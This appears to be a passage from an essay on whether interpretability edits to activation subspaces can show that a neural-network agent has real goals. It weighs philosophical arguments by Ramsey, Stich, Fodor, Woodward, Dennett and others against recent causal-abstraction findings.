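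That copy could supply the missing source run. A researcher could give both models the same prompt and copy states from the original into the trained model, one group of layers at a time, to see where the objective's influence disappears. But if the training changed how later layers respond to the same states, as with the fixed filters in the Sokoban agent, copying earlier states from the original would leave the objective in place.

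## Whether a distributed variable is a real cause

A search might find a rotated subspace that does everything a goal variable should. Copying its value from one run into a second would send the agent to the first run's target, on new grids and by sensible routes, and swapping the whole state would do the same. One could still ask whether the subspace causes the behaviour or is only a convenient description of what thousands of neurons do. Philosophers debated much the same question around 1990, when networks had only a few units and nobody was editing subspaces.

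### An argument that distributed networks have no beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then there are no beliefs. They say the argument extends to desires and similar states, so it would cover goals too. In outline:

1. Common-sense psychology treats beliefs and desires as discrete states that have a meaning and cause behaviour.
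2. Networks that store information in a widely distributed way have no such states.
3. Human minds are networks of this kind.

Therefore, people have no beliefs or desires.

Ramsey and colleagues take no position on premise 3. For premise 1, they give the example of Alice, who goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire could have taken her there. Common sense allows that only one of them did. Beliefs also seem to come and go one at a time. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

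To support premise 2, they trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It also correctly judged "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set. Each answer depends on many weights and hidden units, and each weight helps store many sentences. So they think it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer.

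Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no part of the difference corresponded to the new sentence. Both networks could model someone who believes that dogs have fur. But Ramsey and colleagues argue that the networks share no feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that would make this belief a natural kind of state.

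A bad theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but the planets exist. In other cases the thing itself is rejected, as when chemists concluded that phlogiston doesn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, because nothing in a network with distributed representations resembles them closely enough. They admit that this is a judgment call.

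### What an edit to a subspace can test

An edit to a subspace is relevant to premise 2. Ramsey and colleagues concede that their network might have a hidden encoding that keeps each sentence separate, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they say their critics must show that such an encoding exists, and at the time the critics could do little more than say it was possible.

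Critics now have more evidence to offer, at least from other networks. In the network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, each pair has its own subspace. The two subspaces use the same neurons, but a researcher can change either one alone. Subspaces also help with the worry about shared features, because two networks can store a variable along different directions and still each have a subspace that plays the same role.

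However, these subspaces are in the activations, and Ramsey and colleagues argue that activation patterns can't be beliefs. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but an activation pattern disappears as soon as the network processes something else. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they see no way for one such disposition to be active while the others are idle.

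This objection matters more for a goal that training has built into the weights, as may be the case in the Sokoban agent, than for one like "fetch the key", which the corridor agent needs only until it has the key. So subspace edits are good evidence against premise 2 for an agent's current goals, but we can learn little from them about its standing goals.

#### Shared units and idle causes

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, attack the reasoning behind premise 2. They read the argument as relying on the assumption that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in those units and connections is active too. They give a concrete model as a counterexample.

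The two-neuron agent is another counterexample. Both neurons are active when it chooses a square, but the choice depends only on their sum, so the wall distance, which their difference encodes, doesn't affect the choice. Any variable that lies along a direction, including the sum and the difference, has its own axis after some rotation. If that made a variable local rather than distributed, premise 2 would apply to very few networks.

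The philosopher Andy Clark suggested a different way to identify which beliefs are active. Someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She wouldn't have called if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she still would have if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. On Clark's proposal, only the first belief caused the call, however much the two overlap in her memory.

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replies with the case of Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows the hotel is closed and the train isn't running. Suppose he thinks only of the train and concludes that the butler is lying. If he hadn't known about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that his belief about the train was not a cause.

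Ablation fails in the same way when a network has a backup, but researchers can go beyond Clark's test by removing the backup too, as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads in GPT-2 small, or by checking what each state contributed in the unedited run. The GPT-2 result doesn't directly answer Ramsey and colleagues, though, because attention heads are separate components rather than information spread over shared weights.

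Stich came to doubt the final step, from "common-sense psychology is badly wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". Whether it follows depends on what the word "belief" refers to. If it refers only to something that fits almost everything people say about beliefs, a few mistakes would be enough to show that beliefs don't exist, and by the same standard neither would most of the things in current science. If it refers to whatever inner state people have been trying to describe, however vaguely, hardly any mistake would be enough, and one might even say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Stich thinks there is no correct theory of reference to settle such cases.

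The same could happen with goals. If an agent's target turned out to be spread over ten layers and to work differently in corridors, some people would say the agent has no goal, and others would say goals are messier than they had thought. The two groups might still agree on the result of every possible edit.

### Whether the components of a pattern are there

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised a different objection in 1990, in response to Paul Smolensky's proposal for building complex thoughts out of vectors. *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996) explains the scheme with the thought that Jack loves Jill. Each thing has a vector, and so does each role, such as subject or object. To put a thing in a role, the network multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. It then adds together the results for each thing in its role.

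Suppose an agent has to fetch two objects in order and stores its plan in this way. The key is (1, 1) and the coin is (1, −1), while "first" is (1, 1) and "second" is (1, −1). The key in first place is then (1, 1, 1, 1), and the coin in second place is (1, −1, −1, 1). Their sum, (2, 0, 0, 2), is the plan "key, then coin". The four possible plans are:

| Plan | State |
|---|---|
| Key, then coin | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
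| Coin, then key | (2, 0, 0, −2) |
| Key, then key | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| Coin, then coin | (2, 0, −2, 0) |

The written phrase "key, then coin" contains the word "key". But when the agent's state is (2, 0, 0, 2), no set of neurons has the values (1, 1, 1, 1). Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that the components of such a pattern can't cause anything, because they don't exist when the whole pattern does. Tetzlaff (2006) defends this argument against several replies in *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation on how honeybees navigate.

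One reply compares a vector's components to the notes in a chord, which the ear can pick out even though their sound waves merge. Tetzlaff answers that the waves are all physically present and pass through one another unchanged, while the components are only terms in a sum. He adds that if the components were present too, Smolensky's network would be an ordinary symbol system on unusual hardware, not the alternative to such systems that Smolensky intended.

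Fodor and McLaughlin also object that there is no unique way to take a vector apart. For example, (2, 0, 0, 2) is also the sum of (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2). Guarini replies that the same is true of sentences. One could split "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", but a system that processes sentences splits them at the spaces. Similarly, a network's wiring can determine how the network takes a vector apart.

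#### Editing one component

Suppose the agent's later layers add the third and fourth numbers to decide what to fetch first. The agent fetches the key if the sum is positive and the coin if it is negative. To choose the second object, the layers subtract the fourth number from the third and apply the same rule. A researcher takes "key, then coin" as the base run and "coin, then key" as the source run.

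| What the edit copies | Edited state | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Third number | (2, 0, 0, 2) | key, then coin |
| Fourth number | (2, 0, 0, −2) | coin, then key |
| Sum of the third and fourth | (2, 0, −2, 0) | coin, then coin |

Copying the sum changes the first object but not the second, which copying any single number can't do here. The sum of the third and fourth numbers is a property of the network's actual state, although Fodor and McLaughlin are right that (1, 1, 1, 1) is not a separate thing in the network. The sum is 2 in the base run, and the agent goes to the key first because the sum is positive. Similarly, a lift that won't move when its passengers weigh more than 600 kilograms in total responds to their total weight, although no passenger weighs that much.

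A different objection is that only the individual neurons have effects, and the sum is just a way of describing their combined activity. According to Tetzlaff, Fodor wouldn't make this objection, since he accepts that there are causes at many levels and that whole activation patterns have effects. Guarini also denies that a more complete account at a lower level would show that there are no causes at the higher one. Chemical explanations would still be legitimate even if nobody could reduce them to quantum mechanics.

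### Interventionism and the choice of variables

Interventionism, developed by the philosopher James Woodward, is the view of causation that best fits these experiments. Roughly, one variable causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that matters, would change the second. Explaining an event means saying what it depended on and how it would have gone if things had been different. On this view, if copying the sum changes what the agent fetches first, that is enough to make the sum a real cause.

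But "nothing else that matters" depends on which variables one uses to describe the network. In the three-neuron network with the dormant pathway, for example, the state is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first two neurons can also be described with rotated coordinates:

$$u = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The output is now $\sqrt{2}(u - v) + h_3$. Changing either $u$ or $v$ while holding the other fixed changes the output, so both are causes of it. On every real input, $u$ and $v$ are equal, so their effects cancel. The two descriptions agree on the result of every edit, but under one the network has a single working pathway, and under the other it has three, two of which cancel. This may be why Makelov and colleagues and their critics could accept the same algebra and still disagree about whether the direction was an illusion.

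Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that requiring variables to be separately changeable doesn't narrow the choice, because any reversible change of variables produces a new set that also meets the requirement. For instance, one could describe the two-object agent by its first object and its second object, or by its first object and whether the second is the same. Suppose the plan is "key, then key", and a researcher changes only the first object, to the coin.

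| Variables | New plan |
|---|---|
| First object, second object | coin, then key |
| First object, same or different | coin, then coin |

Each description correctly predicts the results of its own edits. They differ only in which edit counts as changing the first object and nothing else.

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a more extreme example. One circuit determines whether two pairs of objects are alike by checking whether each pair matches and comparing the results. A second circuit checks whether the first pair matches, but computes its final answer directly from all four objects. No part of it represents whether the second pair matches. A researcher can still define that variable, because the second pair matches exactly when "the first pair matches" and the final answer have the same value. To set the variable to "no match", the researcher has to rewire the circuit so that its answer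 is always the opposite of whether the first pair matches. The second circuit then behaves just as the first would with the same variable set to "no match".

### When an abstraction explains

Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm, at least in a minimal sense. For them, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after some permitted change of variables. If every change is permitted, the theorem on unrestricted maps makes implementation nearly trivial. They respond by separating implementation from explanation, so a true claim that a network implements an algorithm may explain very little.

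On their account, such a claim is explanatory mostly because it helps predict behaviour nobody has observed yet. Suppose a child correctly judges whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike. If she does this by comparing two judgments of sameness, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she can't, her mental representation isn't of sameness in general. They also cite work from 2025 in which finding a model's internal variables helped predict how it would do on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as price comparisons in Turkish lira.

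By this standard, "first object, second object" describes the agent better than "first object, same or different". If the researcher adds a lamp to the grid, the first description needs only one more value for each variable. The second description no longer works, because "different" doesn't determine what the second object is. It also has no fixed direction for "different". Changing "same" to "different" means adding (0, 0, −2, 2) to the state if the first object is the key, and (0, 0, 2, −2) if it is the coin.

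This gives some reason to prefer linear maps, since variables native to the network are more likely to generalize to new inputs. But Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of systems and tasks.

They also adopt three conditions for a state to represent something: the state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent it. Probes test the first condition and interventions test the second. The third is hard to apply to goals, because goals aren't true or false. The closest equivalent may be a stored target that differs from the instruction. If an agent told to fetch the key has "coin" in its target subspace and walks efficiently to the coin, the error is in the target rather than the route.

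### Several explanations for one network

The question is harder when several quite different algorithms pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that this happens even in tiny networks. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or looking for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

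Researchers tested two candidate algorithms against every set of neurons and found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They also started from the network, looking for parts that compute the function on their own, and found 85 such circuits. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways.

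The problem was worse in larger networks. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

These numbers probably overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can hold a variable in one layer and pass it to the next. Both explanations are then correct. "Exclusive or" also has only four input combinations (apart from some added noise), and a yes-or-no variable can divide four cases in only seven ways, so different hypotheses will often make identical predictions. When the researchers trained a network to compute more functions at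 once, the number of explanations fell significantly, up to about four functions.

They acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve it, because one extra node seems a poor reason to reject a completely different account.

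#### Interpretation or weak tests

Sometimes the competing explanations make different predictions that nobody has tested yet, as with subspaces for "key" and "west" when the key has always been in the west. In that case there is a fact about which goal the agent has, but the tests so far are too weak to reveal it. The results with several functions suggest that at least some of the ambiguity in the small networks is of this kind.

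In other cases, no experiment could distinguish the descriptions, because they predict the same result for every edit on every input, as they do for $u$ and $v$. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They suggest that one could accept this and judge explanations by whether they allow prediction and control. Someone who wants to redirect the two-object agent could use either pair of variables.

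This makes goals partly a matter of interpretation, but probably less than it seems. Whether the agent has two goals, or one goal and a rule about whether to repeat it, may be a matter of interpretation. Under either interpretation, adding (0, 0, −2, −2) to any state in which the key comes first makes the agent start with the coin and leaves the second object unchanged. An agent that had memorised a separate move for every grid might need a different edit for each one. With an unrestricted map, all of those edits could be labelled "changing the target", but the label wouldn't produce a single edit that works on every grid.

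### Goals without inner variables

All of this assumes that any goal an agent has is something inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of an alternative view, that a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal is a good way to predict what it does. On this view, the goal is a pattern in behaviour. Stich notes that on the version Dennett often seems to endorse, no discovery about a creature's inner mechanisms could show that it lacks beliefs and desires, as long as it behaves appropriately. Frances Egan has similarly argued that common-sense psychology places no substantive constraints on the mind's internal structure.

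If this is right, premise 1 of Ramsey and colleagues' argument is false, and so is premise 1 of the argument from a failed edit, that every goal requires an internal variable. The Sokoban agent would have the goal of getting boxes onto targets because it does so on many different boards, whether or not any activation represents that goal. Failed edits would be at most evidence about how the agent achieves the goal, not evidence that it lacks the goal.

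This is close to how people ordinarily talk about goals, and it avoids the mistake of denying that an agent has a goal because one edit did nothing. But it leaves out which internal change would redirect the agent. Suppose three agents always fetch the key when told to. The first stores its target as it walks, the second rereads the instruction before every move, and the third was trained only to fetch keys and ignores the instruction. Each has the goal of fetching the key on the grids where they behave alike, but overwriting a stored target would redirect only the first. Redirecting the second requires editing the instruction or what the agent reads from it, and redirecting the third may require new weights.

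A defender of Dennett could reply that these agents would behave differently in other situations, so the pattern differs. If someone erases the instruction halfway down the corridor, the second agent gets lost and the other two do not. If the instruction names the coin, only the third still fetches the key. Tests like these narrow down where to look, but they don't identify the layer or direction to edit.

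Mathematical results on what behaviour implies about internal structure have the same limitation. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe several theorems under which any agent that behaves in a certain way must have a corresponding internal structure. None of the theorems specifies how the agent encodes that structure. An agent's behaviour could therefore guarantee that it has a goal variable, but a researcher still couldn't tell from this whether a particular edit would affect that variable.
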